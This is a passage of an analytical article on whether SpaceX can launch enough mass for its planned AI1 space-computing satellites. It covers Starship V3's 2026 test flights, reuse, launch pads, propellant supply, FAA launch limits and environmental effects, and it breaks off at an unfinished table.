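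SpaceX wouldn't have to replace satellites at first, so the early years would understate the cost of maintaining the constellation. Each year, capacity in orbit grows by the power launched that year minus the power launched one satellite lifetime earlier. Suppose SpaceX launched 1 GW in the first year, 10 GW in the second and 100 GW in every later year, with satellites that last five years. It would have 311 GW in orbit at the end of the fifth year without having replaced anything. Retirements would remove 1 GW in the sixth year and 10 GW in the seventh. From the eighth year on, they would remove 100 GW a year, and the constellation would stop growing even though SpaceX was still launching 100 GW a year.

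Some chips will also fail before their satellites retire. Allowing for the failures Forethought expects over five years lowers AI1's 70 kW per ton to about 54 kW and raises the number of launches needed to maintain a terawatt from 28,600 a year to about 37,000.

Moving retired satellites to a distant disposal orbit takes propellant, which adds to each satellite's mass at launch. Ars Technica's account of the disposal plan draws on a filing SpaceX made on 29 May with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites. By that account, about 40,000 of the 200,000 satellites retired each year would burn up in the atmosphere, and SpaceX would move some or all of the other 160,000 outward to a disposal orbit. With electric thrusters, climbing from 600 km to 2,000 km, a height chosen here for illustration, would use propellant equal to about 3% of the satellite's mass,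 or 70 kg for AI1. A much higher disposal orbit would take several times as much.

### From 2,500 tonnes a year to a million

SpaceX already launches most of the world's cargo. It delivered 1,210 tonnes in 2023, 1,699 in 2024 and 2,213 in 2025. On the August call, Musk put the current rate at roughly 2,500 tons a year, compared with about 300 for the rest of the world. His figure for SpaceX looks a little high, since Gwynne Shotwell, the company's president, reported 1,041 tons in 78 launches for the first half of 2026, or about 2,080 tons a year.

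If Falcon carried 2,500 tonnes of AI1 satellites a year and nothing else, it would add 175 MW. One gigawatt needs almost six times that tonnage. Falcon's total grew by 30% in 2025, and at that rate SpaceX would take about 23 years to get from 2,500 tonnes a year to a million.

Twenty-five fully loaded Starship V3 flights would carry as much as a year of Falcon launches. Musk told analysts that SpaceX aims to deliver well over 1 million tons a year and "probably ultimately 10 million". At 100 kW per tonne, 10 million tonnes would meet the terawatt target exactly. At AI1's power per tonne, the same mass would provide 700 GW.

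He also gave a nearer goal, saying he expected SpaceX to be flying Starship at least once a day "probably a year from now", or around August 2027. That would be up from four flights between May and November 2026. One launch a day would deliver 36,500 tonnes a year, about 15 times Falcon's total. That mass of AI1 satellites would add 2.6 GW of peak power, or 2.0 GW of average power, each year.

One flight a day would therefore be enough for Musk's target of 1 GW a year, even with a 50-tonne payload and average power, as long as nearly every flight carried AI1 satellites. It would fall far short of 10 GW a year, which would need four full V3 loads a day even on the most favourable figures.

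AI1 will share Starship with Starlink. Musk expects to launch about ten times as many Starlink V3 satellites as the present generation. If that means ten times today's 9,600 broadband satellites, SpaceX would need 1,600 flights to launch them at 60 per flight. Replacing them every five years would take 320 flights a year, almost all the flights available if Starship launched once a day. SpaceX also plans to use Starship to launch new satellites for its mobile phone service and to fly to the Moon.

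### Building satellites on the Moon

SpaceX has described two ways to reach a terawatt a year. In the merger announcement, as quoted in IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Acquires xAI to Develop Space-Based AI*, Musk wrote that "there is a path to launching 1 terawatt per year from Earth". Four months later, the company told investors in its prospectus that a base on the Moon would enable growth on that scale. Both statements can be true if the Moon is the cheaper route, but the prospectus gives investors less reason to expect hundreds of launches a day from Earth.

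For anything much larger than a terawatt, Musk's proposal depends on factories on the Moon that would make satellites from lunar materials. A mass driver, a long track that accelerates cargo with electromagnets, would launch them off the surface without a rocket. Manufacturing Digital's *Manufacturing on the Moon* quotes Musk's estimate that this could put 500 to 1,000 TW of AI satellites into deep space each year.

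The launch is physically feasible because the Moon has almost no atmosphere, so an object can leave the ground at full speed without burning up, and its gravity is weak enough that 2.4 km/s is enough to escape. Giving one tonne that speed takes about 790 kilowatt-hours of electricity before losses, which a tonne of AI1 satellite produces in about 11 hours.

The length of the track depends on how much acceleration the satellites can withstand. At five times Earth's gravity, roughly what a satellite might experience on a rocket, the track would need to be 58 km long. At 100 times Earth's gravity, it would need to be only 2.9 km long, but a satellite full of thin folded panels would have to be much stronger, and probably heavier.

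Manufacturing is the larger problem. At 100 kW per tonne, 500 to 1,000 TW a year means building 5 to 10 billion tonnes of satellites a year, about 2.5 to 5 times the world's annual steel production. Musk also wrote that the scheme could harness "a non-trivial percentage of the Sun's power". Adding 1,000 TW of computing a year would take 3.8 billion years to reach 1% of the Sun's output, even if no satellite ever wore out. The claim makes sense only if the factories keep multiplying for a very long time, which seems to be what Musk has in mind. In August he talked of robots expanding lunar industry until the computing launched into space was 1,000 or even a million times the scale of Earth's economy, and conceded that this "sounds totally nuts".

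On that call he mentioned making solar panels and radiators on the Moon. It would be sensible to start with these parts, because they account for much of a satellite's mass and are far simpler to make than advanced chips. But if the computers still came from Earth, a terawatt of AI1 satellites would need 3.3 million tonnes of them a year, or 33,000 Starship loads of 100 tonnes. Launching complete satellites from Earth would take 143,000 loads.

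The saving could easily disappear, because other Starships have to refuel a Moon-bound Starship in orbit. If each cargo flight needed more than about three refuelling flights, SpaceX would launch more rockets from Earth than it would without going to the Moon. Public estimates of the refuelling flights needed for a lunar landing have generally been higher than three. The proposal would reduce launches from Earth only if SpaceX also made most of the computer on the Moon, or sent bare chips and built the rest there.

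SpaceX has not yet landed a Starship on the Moon. Shotwell said in August that the company would dock with NASA's Orion spacecraft in 2027, then land cargo without a crew, and then land astronauts in 2028.

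## What Starship V3 has done in flight

SpaceX flew Starship V3 four times between May and November 2026. The rocket first reached orbit on the third flight, and the launch tower caught its upper stage, called Ship, on the fourth. Those two flights put 52 working satellites into orbit. SpaceX has not yet recovered a V3 booster, flown any Ship twice or carried a 100-tonne load.

### Flights 12 and 13: just short of orbit

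Flight 12, on 22 May, was V3's debut and the first launch from Starbase's second pad. SpaceX had originally built a different booster for the flight, but a high-pressure gas tank on that booster burst during a ground test in November 2025, and the fragments tore open its oxygen tank. SpaceX tried to launch the replacement on 21 May, but a hydraulic pin on one of the tower's arms failed to retract.

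SpaceX wanted the Ship to climb almost to orbit, release a stack of dummy satellites and splash down in the Indian Ocean, while the booster practised a landing in the Gulf of Mexico. The Ship's path peaked at 195 km, and the low point of its orbit would have been 7 km below sea level. At the peak, the Ship was about 60 metres per second, or less than 1%, short of orbital speed. SpaceX kept it below orbital speed as a safety measure, so that it would come down in the Indian Ocean even if none of its engines restarted. From a low orbit, a Ship that couldn't restart its engines would eventually fall at an unplanned location.

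One of the Ship's three vacuum engines failed less than a minute after ignition. The other five engines burned for about a minute longer than planned to make up the lost speed. The Ship then released 20 dummy satellites and two modified Starlinks that photographed its heat shield. SpaceX skipped a planned engine restart in space because of the engine failure. During re-entry, the Ship tested the banking turns it would need to return to Starbase, and it splashed down under control.

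The booster did much worse. It flipped too quickly after separation, only 20 engines relit for the flight back, and most of those failed within seconds. Only one engine lit for the landing, and the booster hit the water at 1,450 km/h. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American launches, grounded Starship until SpaceX had investigated. The agency closed the investigation in July, according to Aviation Week's *SpaceX Gears Up For Starship Flight Test July 16*.

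Flight 13, on 24 July, followed a similar path with real satellites. The Ship released 20 Starlink V3s, some with cameras to inspect its heat shield (Cameron and Kovac, 2026, *SpaceX launches Starship on successful test flight*). The satellites burned up in the atmosphere as planned. The Ship practised its landing over the Indian Ocean and was the first to stay in one piece after tipping over into the water.

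SpaceX could therefore study a Ship that had been through re-entry almost four months before the tower caught one. The YouTube channel What about it!? said the Ship got back to Starbase 78 days after launch, in a summary that SunkenCiv (2026) reposted as *Did SpaceX Discover A Starship Problem?*

Aviation Week's *SpaceX Nails Test Objectives For Starship-Super Heavy Flight 13* called the flight a successful full-duration test, which is fair for the Ship. The booster flew back towards the coast properly this time, but it lit only 10 of the 13 engines it needed for landing, then lost five of those and exploded when it hit the water.

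SpaceX learned a good deal about delivering satellites from the two flights, because the Ship came so close to orbital speed that it did nearly everything needed to reach orbit. On both flights, the dispenser released its full stack of 20 or more satellites. The Ship also reached its planned path with an engine out and survived re-entry. SpaceX had not yet tried the short burn that would put the Ship into orbit or the one that would bring it back down.

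### Flight 14: the first satellites in orbit

SpaceX planned Flight 14 for 22 September and launched it on the 28th. The plan was to reach orbit for the first time, deploy 26 Starlink V3 satellites and bring the Ship down after about 10 hours (Wall, 2026, *SpaceX's next Starship launch will lift off on Sept. 22*).

One of the Ship's six engines shut down early during the climb, but flight controllers went ahead with the orbit. The Ship reached an altitude of about 275 km and released all 26 satellites. SpaceX then checked the vehicle, cut the flight from six orbits to just under two, and brought the Ship down in the Pacific about three hours after launch. The booster lost several engines during its descent but made a controlled splashdown in the Gulf, the best return of any V3 booster so far.

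Starship had now delivered cargo that stayed in space, the first thing AI1 needs from it. AI1's planned orbit is more than twice as high, but the satellites could use their own thrusters to climb the rest of the way, as the Starlinks do. The early return didn't affect the delivery, but it postponed the test of whether a Ship could spend many hours in orbit and then restart its engines. SpaceX needed that result before aiming a Ship at the launch tower.

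The engine failures are a bigger concern. The Ship lost one engine on two of the four V3 ascents, so two of 24 engines failed. If engines failed independently at that rate, about one flight in twelve would lose two or more. Four flights are far too few to establish a rate, and SpaceX will probably make the engines more reliable, as it did with Falcon 9's.

Both times, the Ship was also carrying well under its advertised payload. With one engine out, the others have to burn for longer, which uses extra propellant. A lightly loaded Ship has more propellant to spare than one carrying 100 tonnes.

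### Flight 15: a day in orbit and a tower catch

On Flight 15, SpaceX tried to catch both stages for the first time. All 33 booster engines fired throughout the climb on 13 November. The Ship's main burn ended just after eight minutes, and a second burn of about 20 seconds put it into a 275 km orbit 26 minutes after liftoff, according to Dinner's *SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test* (2026).

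SpaceX allowed 42 minutes for releasing the 26 satellites, or about 97 seconds each. At that pace, releasing 46 AI1 satellites would take roughly an hour and a quarter. The Ship has to wait most of a day before it can return to its launch site, so unloading would not lengthen the mission.

The Ship circled Earth 14 times before the tower caught it on 14 November, according to CNBC reporting cited in EconoTimes' *Starship Flight 15 Catches Ship as Super Heavy Explodes Before Splashdown* (2026). The long flight tested whether the Ship could keep enough propellant to leave orbit and land while passing repeatedly between sunlight and shadow. Its liquid methane boils at about −161°C and its liquid oxygen at −183°C. No earlier Ship had spent more than about three hours in flight. This one restarted an engine after more than 20 hours, a burn SpaceX needed to control where the Ship came down.

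The catch also required far more precision than an ocean landing. A Ship can land in the sea a few metres off target, but to be caught it has to stop between the tower's two arms, at the right height and almost upright. SpaceX managed this on the first attempt, as it had with Super Heavy in 2024. One catch isn't enough to estimate how often catches will succeed. At one flight a day, even a 99% success rate would mean losing three or four Ships a year, possibly along with a launch tower.

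### What happened to the Flight 15 booster

Reports disagree about how the booster's flight ended. Dinner wrote on launch day that it made a controlled splashdown in the Gulf, while CNBC reported that it exploded before reaching the water. Spectators at Starbase heard a sonic boom and saw a "fiery plunge", according to Boyle (2026) in *SpaceX Launches Starship But Passes Up Booster Catch for Safety's Sake*.

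The following day, *SpaceX says Starship Flight 15 booster aborted 'chopsticks' catch* (Malik, 2026) quoted Dan Huot, who was commentating for SpaceX. About seven hours into the mission, Huot said the booster had initially been "go" for a catch, but late in its coast back its systems detected a guidance problem, abandoned the catch and switched to a backup landing point offshore.

Malik reports that the flight termination system then set off its explosive charges, which are meant to destroy a rocket before it can endanger people. The booster blew up a few feet above the waves, about six and a half minutes after liftoff. It had therefore steered away from the tower under control, as the early reports suggested, but it didn't survive to float in the Gulf.

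SpaceX later attributed the diversion to low fuel mass, which ended the boostback burn early, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Catches Starship as Flight 15 Booster Diverts Offshore* (2026). This burn reverses the booster's course after separation, and Huot said that 32 of the 33 engines had lit for it. The two explanations are consistent, since a booster that stops the burn too soon will fall short of the tower, and its guidance system should then divert it to the sea.

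A fuel shortage would matter more to the AI1 plan than a software fault. Flight 15 carried roughly half of V3's advertised payload. With a heavier payload, the booster must either burn more propellant on the way up, leaving less for its return, or release the Ship at a lower speed, leaving the Ship to do more of the climb. If the booster ran low on propellant with half a load, SpaceX needs more margin before it can recover both stages from a 100-tonne flight. The cause could also be something easier to fix, such as a leak or a faulty reading.

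### The heat shield after the catch

Catching Ship 42 gave SpaceX its first chance to examine a heat shield that had returned from orbit without landing in the sea. Photographs showed one torn-off tile, scrape marks, discoloured steel and what might be cracks, according to *Ship 42* (Lausson, 2026). In a summary that SunkenCiv (2026) reposted as *Musk Just Revealed Starship V4, and It Changes Everything*, What about it!? put the loss at one tile out of about 18,000 and blamed the tower's arms for the scrapes.

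The rainbow colours on the steel are a rough record of temperature. Hot stainless steel forms a thin oxide film, and the colour depends on the film's thickness. In air, the first tints appear at around 300°C. Stainless steel is still strong at that temperature, whereas NASA had to keep the Space Shuttle's aluminium frame below about 175°C. Starship's steel hull is one reason a Ship can survive losing a tile.

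The heat shield largely determines how soon a Ship can fly again. Super Heavy turns back at a fraction of orbital speed, so it needs no tiles. A Ship returning on an easterly path enters the atmosphere at about 7.4 km/s. At that speed, each kilogram of the vehicle has more than six times as much kinetic energy as a kilogram of TNT releases when it explodes. The air takes away most of that energy, and the tiles have to keep the rest from reaching the hull.

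Ceramic tiles are light and resist heat well, but they are brittle. A cracked tile can look sound and then fail on the next flight, so every tile needs checking. At ten seconds a tile, one inspector would need 50 hours to check 18,000. SpaceX can speed this up with cameras and software, or design the Ship to survive the loss of several tiles so that it can leave minor damage unrepaired. It will probably need both, because replacing even a few dozen tiles between flights would make airline-style operation impossible.

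Some specialists doubt that tiles can ever work this way. Dan Rasky, who studied heat shield materials at NASA for nearly four decades, called Starship's present system a "dead-end" for full and rapid reuse (Lapointe, 2026, *Starship's Heat Shield Looked Great After Flight 13*). Rasky examined images of the Flight 13 Ship with Charles Camarda, a former astronaut, and Charles Miller, who headed the Trump administration's NASA transition team.

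That was in July, and the catch has since weakened part of the case. The shield lost one tile over 14 orbits and a re-entry, so it looks good enough to protect the Ship on one flight. But Rasky's objection was to rapid reuse, and SpaceX can only answer it by flying a used shield again with little work in between. The possible cracks matter more for reuse than the missing tile, because one tile is easy to find and replace, while widespread cracking would mean stripping and retiling large areas.

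AI1 missions would be harder on the tiles. A Ship returning from a sun-synchronous orbit meets the air at about 7.9 km/s, because it isn't travelling in the same direction as the rotating atmosphere. It would have to shed about 14% more energy than on an easterly return. The peak heating rate rises roughly with the cube of speed, so it would be about a fifth higher. SpaceX can reduce the peak by flying a shallower descent, but the tiles would then stay hot for longer.

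SpaceX won't use Ship 42 to test how a heat shield holds up on a second flight. A day after the catch, *Elon Musk is already planning a bigger Starship* (Gene, 2026) reported that the ship could fly again within weeks. Within another week, Musk had said that it would go on display as a museum piece, according to *SpaceX will retire 1st Starship upper stage ever caught by 'chopsticks'* (Wall, 2026).

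The decision doesn't necessarily mean the Ship has hidden damage. SpaceX also put on display the first Falcon 9 booster it landed, in December 2015, and didn't launch a used one until 15 months later. It would be natural to keep the first Ship it caught. But SpaceX has given up its earliest chance to learn what a second flight requires, and it will have to catch another Ship to get another chance.

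### Which parts of reuse SpaceX has demonstrated

SpaceX has caught and reflown only earlier versions of the booster. It caught its first Super Heavy on Flight 5, in October 2024. The following month it called off a second attempt because the launch had damaged the tower. It caught two more boosters on Flights 7 and 8, in January and March 2025.

Both boosters caught in 2025 flew again, but no Super Heavy has flown three times. The Flight 7 booster flew again on Flight 9 in May 2025, 131 days after its first launch, with 29 of its 33 engines reused. Fortune (2025) reported that SpaceX had no plans to catch it and was pushing it to its limits. It broke up before reaching the water. The Flight 8 booster flew again on Flight 11 in October 2025, 221 days after its first launch, with 24 reused engines, and made a planned splashdown.

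| Step | Earlier versions | V3, up to Flight 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Tower catches Super Heavy | 3 times | Never |
| Super Heavy flies again | 2 boosters | Never |
| Tower catches a Ship | Never | Once |
| A Ship flies again | Never | Never |
| SpaceX recovers both stages from one flight | Never | Never |

SpaceX caught Super Heavy on three of the first four flights on which it planned to, which shows that catching works for a booster of this size. Those earlier catches are weaker evidence for V3, which has different engines, fuel lines and grid fins. None of the four V3 boosters has come back intact. Three had engine trouble on the way down, and the fourth, on Flight 15, was one engine short for the burn back towards the coast.

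SpaceX is already planning another redesign, Starship V4. Musk wrote in November that the V4 Ship would be about 70 m long, with nine engines instead of six and over 60% more propellant, as Gene reported. V4 might carry up to twice V3's payload, but SpaceX would have to prove catches and reflights again with a heavier vehicle, perhaps soon after making them routine with V3.

All eight V3 stages flown so far have been new. Together they used 156 Raptor engines, 39 per flight. SpaceX has already delivered satellites this way, but it has to build a whole rocket for every load. The loads are also still small. The two orbital flights together delivered about as much as SpaceX says a single V3 can carry.

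### Flight 16

As of 7 December, SpaceX had fired all six engines of Ship 43 on the ground and planned to launch Flight 16 on 16 December at the earliest. That would be 33 days after Flight 15, the shortest gap yet between two Starship flights (Lausson, 2026, *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship en 33 jours*).

*SpaceX年底發射排程滿檔 星艦第16次試飛預計12月中旬登場* (林, 2026) reported that the rocket will pair that Ship with Booster 23 and carry another 26 Starlink V3s. SpaceX is expected to repeat the Flight 15 mission. Catching both stages would be the first complete recovery of a Starship and would give SpaceX two used stages to fly again. A second successful catch of a Ship would also suggest that the first was not luck.

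Flight 16 can't demonstrate reuse, because both stages are new, and if it carries another 26 satellites, it won't test the 100-tonne payload either. In October, What about it!? described a NASA chart that put the first catch and the first reuse of a V3 booster before the end of 2026. The catch is still possible by then, but to meet the date for reuse, SpaceX would have to recover Booster 23 and launch it again within about two weeks. SpaceX's fastest reflight of a Super Heavy so far took more than four months.

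## What limits how often Starship can fly

Every Starship flight needs a free launch pad, a rocket that is ready to go, a full load of propellant and government permission, so whichever is scarcest limits how often Starship can fly. US agencies have given environmental approval for up to 145 Starship launches a year across three sites, and a gigawatt of AI1 satellites would take 143. AI1 would get only some of the approved flights, because Starlink and NASA need Starship too.

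The main limit at present is the supply of rockets, because SpaceX still builds a new one for every flight. If reuse works, the main limit will probably become permission to launch.

### Launch pads

The number of pads and the time each one needs between launches set a ceiling:

launches per year = pads × 365 ÷ pad turnaround in days

A single pad would have to launch every 2.6 days to reach 143 launches a year. With five pads, each would have almost 13 days between launches.

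In August 2026, Gwynne Shotwell said SpaceX had one active Starship launch pad at Starbase in Texas, a second in "active build" there and three under construction in Florida, according to the maritime magazine WorkBoat. The active one is Pad 2, where SpaceX placed the Flight 14 booster in September, according to Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX’s Super Heavy booster arrives at pad* (2026). Pad 1 last launched a Starship in October 2025, on Flight 11, before SpaceX began rebuilding it.

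One of the Florida pads is at Launch Complex 39A in NASA's Kennedy Space Center. The other two are at pad 37, the former Delta IV site in the neighbouring Cape Canaveral Space Force Station. Pad 39A is the furthest along. In October, *'Things are going super well at 39A'* (Wall, 2026) reported that the first Florida launch might be a few months away. On 7 December, *Launch Complex 39A ready for liftoff as SpaceX moves Starship pieces* (Bower, 2026) reported that officials considered the pad ready and that parts of a Starship were on their way there.

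Launches from Pad 2 have been 46 to 66 days apart, and SpaceX plans to cut the gap to 33 days for Flight 16. At one launch per pad every 33 days, five pads would allow 55 launches a year. The pads could probably support many more, because SpaceX wasn't always waiting for the pad. After Flight 12, for example, the FAA grounded the rocket. SpaceX has not yet had enough rockets to show how quickly it can get a pad ready again.

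Landings also take up pad time. The tower has to catch the booster about seven minutes after launch and the Ship as much as a day later, so one mission can use the tower three times. SpaceX's plans for 39A include separate landing pads and towers, which would free up time at the launch tower.

At the 39 launches a day needed for 100 GW a year, five pads would each have to launch every three hours, which is hard to imagine for a rocket that must be stacked and fuelled each time. To increase its launch capacity, SpaceX plans to build Starbase Louisiana, a $100 billion site on the Gulf coast with ten pads. Louisiana Economic Development's *SpaceX Launches New Era of Commercial Spaceflight with $100 Billion Louisiana Campus* gives 2027 as the start of construction and 2029 as the earliest launch date. Even with all 15 pads working, each would have to launch about every nine hours.

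### Ships and boosters

The number of stages SpaceX needs depends on how long each one takes to fly again:

stages needed = launches per day × turnaround in days

The formula applies separately to Ships and boosters. The table gives the number of each, rounded up.

| Turnaround of each stage | For 143 launches a year | For 39 launches a day |
|---|---|---|
| 131 days, the fastest Super Heavy reflight so far | 52 | 5,109 |
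| 30 days | 12 | 1,170 |
| 9 days | 4 | 351 |
| 1 day | 1 | 39 |

SpaceX first reused a Falcon 9 booster in 2017 and took until March 2025 to refly one after nine days. If SpaceX could refly both stages of Starship that quickly, four complete rockets and a few spares would be enough to launch a gigawatt of AI1 satellites a year.

Even with a perfect heat shield, the Ship can't match the booster's turnaround because it has to wait in orbit until it can reach the launch site. Its orbit keeps nearly the same orientation in space while Earth turns underneath. During one low orbit, which takes about 90 minutes, Earth's rotation carries Starbase about 2,250 km east. A Ship can steer to one side as it falls through the atmosphere, but probably not nearly that far. The launch site passes under the orbit twice a day, once where the Ship is heading north and once where it is heading south, and the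 Ship has to reach the crossing point at the same moment as the site.

For the near-polar orbit that AI1 needs, the two crossings come about 12 hours apart. A Ship launched south from Florida could therefore return in half a day, approaching over Cuba. If it missed that chance, it could return about 12 hours later, heading south over the eastern United States. At 39 launches a day, SpaceX would always have 20 to 39 Ships in orbit waiting to return.

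Turnaround determines the size of the fleet, while the number of flights each stage survives determines how many SpaceX must build:

new stages per year = launches per year ÷ flights per stage

If SpaceX discarded both stages every time, 143 launches a year would use 5,577 Raptor engines, or 15 a day. If it recovered every booster but lost every Ship, it would need about 860 engines a year, or 2.4 a day. If each stage lasted ten flights, it would need about 1.5 a day.

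SpaceX has given few production figures to compare with these. It made one Raptor every two days in 2021 and one a day in 2022, according to Wccftech's *SpaceX Has Built Nearly 400 Starship Raptor Rocket Engines*. NASASpaceflight's *New Raptor Factory under construction at SpaceX McGregor amid continued engine testing* (2021) reported that Musk planned to make two to four a day at a new factory in McGregor, Texas. *Raptor 3 testing ramps up at SpaceX McGregor* (Alcantarilla Romera, 2025) reported 24 engine firings there in one week. If SpaceX fires every new engine at least once before delivery, it finished no more than 3.4 engines a day that week, and probably fewer, since some firings were development tests.

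At two to four engines a day, SpaceX could build engines for 19 to 37 complete rockets a year, which is plenty for a test programme. The same output might support 143 flights a year with disposable Ships, if SpaceX could reuse the boosters and build a Ship every two and a half days. Investment analysts quoted in *Starship’s path to reusability looks murky after SpaceX’s S-1* (2026) expect an intermediate phase like this, in which Ship production and booster refurbishment limit the flight rate.

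SpaceX is building an assembly hall in Texas, called Gigabay, with 24 workstations and a target of 1,000 rockets a year, according to Basenor's *Inside SpaceX's Starship Factory*. To reach that target, each workstation would have to complete a Ship and a booster about every nine days. The rockets would need 39,000 engines a year, or 107 a day. If each stage could fly 100 times, even 14,300 launches a year would use up only 143 Ships and 143 boosters. It is difficult to see why SpaceX would want to build 1,000 of each a year, unless it expected to lose a lot of stages or send thousands of Ships to Mars.

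### Propellant

Raptor burns about 3.6 tonnes of oxygen for every tonne of methane, so Starship V3's full propellant load of 5,250 tonnes is roughly 1,140 tonnes of methane and 4,110 tonnes of oxygen.

| | Per launch | 143 launches a year | 14,300 launches a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methane | 1,140 t | 163,000 t | 16.3 million t |
| Oxygen | 4,110 t | 588,000 t | 58.8 million t |
| Methane as a share of US gas production | – | 0.02% | 2% |

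The United States produces roughly 770 million tonnes of natural gas a year, so there is enough methane even for launching 100 GW of satellites a year. Oxygen comes from the air, but separating and liquefying it takes about 500 kilowatt-hours per tonne. For 14,300 launches a year, the oxygen plants would draw about 3.4 GW continuously.

The difficulty is delivering propellant to the launch site. *Fuel supply is a bottleneck for Starship* describes the problem at Starbase, where SpaceX also needs large quantities of liquid nitrogen to chill the equipment that loads the rocket. In Florida, contractors will truck methane and oxygen to 39A until SpaceX builds a plant there, according to the FAA's *Record of Decision for SpaceX Starship-Super Heavy Launch Vehicle*. If a road tanker carries 20 tonnes, one launch takes more than 260 loads. A coastal road could handle the roughly 32 tankers a day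 needed for 44 launches a year, but 39 launches a day would require more than 10,000 tankers a day.

Propellant supply looks easier to expand than the other limits because propellant plants and pipelines are ordinary industrial projects. The Louisiana site would have its own methane production and power generation, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post's *SpaceX to build $100 billion Starship rocket complex in Louisiana*. It would not have a rocket factory, so SpaceX would ship Starships there from Texas.

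### Permission to launch

US agencies have set a yearly maximum at each of the three sites.

| Site | Starship pads | Launches a year | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starbase, Texas | 2 | 25 | Authorised by the FAA |
| Pad 39A, Florida | 1 | 44 | Environmental review complete |
| Pad 37, Florida | 2 | 76 | Air Force approval depends on an airspace study |
| Total | 5 | 145 | |

These numbers come from environmental reviews, which examine how the launches would affect people and wildlife nearby. The FAA wrote in its 39A ruling that completing the review "does not guarantee" a launch licence, because SpaceX must also meet requirements on safety, risk and insurance against damage. Even a licensed rocket can stop flying for weeks while the company investigates an accident.

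Pad 37 accounts for more than half the total, and its status is the least settled. According to the Department of the Air Force's *Starship-Super Heavy at Cape Canaveral Space Force Station Environmental Impact Statement* page, SpaceX may rebuild the site and test rockets there. Before any launch, the FAA must finish studying the effect on air traffic, and the Air Force must issue a revised decision. Without pad 37, the total falls to 69.

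SpaceX has asked to launch much more often from Texas, and the FAA's *Notice of Intent to Prepare a Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement* (2026) opened a review of up to 100 launches a year at Starbase in a first phase and 456 in a second, which would follow "within several years". Second-phase launches would take place only from Monday to Friday, so 456 a year would average nearly two every weekday. The three sites could together support 220 launches a year in Starbase's first phase and 576 in its second.

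That review has only begun. The FAA moved its public meetings online and extended the first comment period to 7 December, according to Jspace News' *FAA extends Starbase comments on SpaceX Starship plan* (2026). It still has to publish a draft, take more comments and reach a decision. Tribou's *FAA dismisses airline, sonic boom concerns* reports that the 39A review took nearly two years. At that pace, the Starbase decision would come in the second half of 2028.

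Launch approval might come sooner if the law changes. The FAA has proposed letting itself waive requirements of 13 federal laws when it licenses launches, including the laws that require environmental reviews and protect endangered species. Johnson (2026) argues against the proposal in *The Launch Rate Is Going Up. Our Oversight Should Too* and points out that the FAA's forecasts range from 500 to 10,000 launches a year. Waiving environmental reviews would remove a cause of delay for SpaceX, but those reviews are also the main way to find out how thousands of launches affect their surroundings.

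Allowing more launches from Texas would be of limited use to AI1, because rockets from Starbase could not launch directly into the satellites' sun-synchronous orbit. That orbit needs a heading of about 190° or 350°, measured clockwise from north. The FAA notice limits the initial heading from Starbase to between 40° and 115°, which is towards the north-east, east or south-east.

Starship could leave Starbase on a heading of 115° and turn south later. If the Ship began to turn at 1.5 km/s, it would need roughly 1.25 km/s more delta-v than in a direct launch. By the rocket equation, that would eliminate nearly all of the 60 to 70 tonnes of payload it might otherwise carry to this orbit. Starbase suits Starlink much better than AI1 because most Starlink satellites fly in less steeply inclined orbits.

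Florida is therefore the more realistic place to launch AI1 for the next few years, though SpaceX would still need the FAA to license a southward path for Starship like the one Falcon 9 uses. The two Florida sites account for 120 of the 145 launches. Even if every one of those 120 carried AI1, there would be fewer than the 143 needed for a gigawatt. Starship could also fly south over the Gulf from Louisiana, but not before 2029.

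### Noise, closures and pollution

The FAA expects half of Starbase's launches and landings to take place between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. In the second phase, with 456 launches and 912 landings a year, people living nearby would hear nearly two launches or landings a night on average. Returning stages also produce sonic booms. More people live near the launch site in Florida, where the FAA approved launches from 39A despite identifying significant environmental concerns, according to Williams (2026), in *Feds issue environmental approval for SpaceX rocket launches in Florida*.

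Air traffic may be harder to accommodate. Before each launch or landing, the FAA closes the airspace where debris could fall, and airlines have to fly around it. The Coast Guard also has to keep ships out of the danger area. A few closures a week are a nuisance, but 39 launches and 78 landings a day would mean a launch or landing every 12 minutes. Even if these were spread over several sites, the closures would overlap so much that they would be effectively permanent. SpaceX could avoid this only by showing that Starship fails rarely enough for aircraft to fly much closer to it, as they do to one another.

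The effects on the upper atmosphere are less certain. Starship burns methane, which produces carbon dioxide, water and less soot than the kerosene in Falcon 9. At 14,300 launches a year, it would emit about 45 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or roughly 0.1% of world emissions. The soot could matter more, because rockets release some of it directly into the stratosphere, where it can stay for years and absorb sunlight. Returning Ships also heat the air enough to make nitrogen oxides, which destroy ozone.

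Satellites that burn up add metal particles to the atmosphere. Scientists sampling the stratosphere from aircraft have found metals from spacecraft in about a tenth of the larger sulphuric acid droplets there. If 40,000 AI1 satellites burned up each year, as Ars Technica's account of SpaceX's disposal plan suggests, they would add about 86,000 tonnes of material a year. Meteoroids add perhaps 10,000 to 20,000 tonnes a year, and a much smaller share of that is aluminium. Scientists don't yet know how that much metal would affect the ozone layer or the climate, and it would be better to find out before the satellites start coming down.

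The FAA's current environmental reviews are unlikely to determine how Starship's pollution affects the climate or the upper atmosphere. The agency left climate change and cumulative effects out of its 39A analysis, citing executive orders and Supreme Court decisions. Its list of topics for the Starbase review includes air quality but not the upper atmosphere. Pollution therefore doesn't limit how often Starship can fly today, but governments could later restrict flights because of it.

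### Flights for Starlink, NASA and other customers

SpaceX needs Starship to launch its next Starlink satellites. Falcon 9 and Falcon Heavy can't deploy Starlink V3 or V2 Mobile, the new satellites for mobile phones, according to the prospectus passages quoted in The Space Review. Each Starship should eventually carry 50 V2 Mobile satellites.

Musk told analysts in August that Starlink V3 needs about 1,000 satellites before customers notice much improvement, and he expected to reach that number around the second quarter of 2027. With 52 in orbit after Flight 15, SpaceX needs another 37 flights at the current 26 satellites per flight, or 16 at the planned 60. The full network Musk describes would take about 1,600 flights, or 160 a year over ten years, which is more than all three sites combined have clearance for.

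NASA's docking test with Orion, Artemis III, is due in mid-2027 and its first crewed landing, Artemis IV, in 2028, according to *Starbase Louisiana* (Dinner, 2026). The docking test needs only one Starship, but a landing needs many because the lander arrives in Earth orbit with nearly empty tanks. Refilling it with 1,600 tonnes of propellant at 100 tonnes per flight takes 16 tanker flights. SpaceX might need fewer if the lander doesn't need full tanks, or more if propellant boils away while the lander waits. It may have to refill a lander twice in 2028, because a cargo landing is planned before the crewed one.

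The table below shows how a year's 145 launches might divide up. The number of satellites and the allowance for customers are illustrative.

| | Flights in a year |
|---|---|
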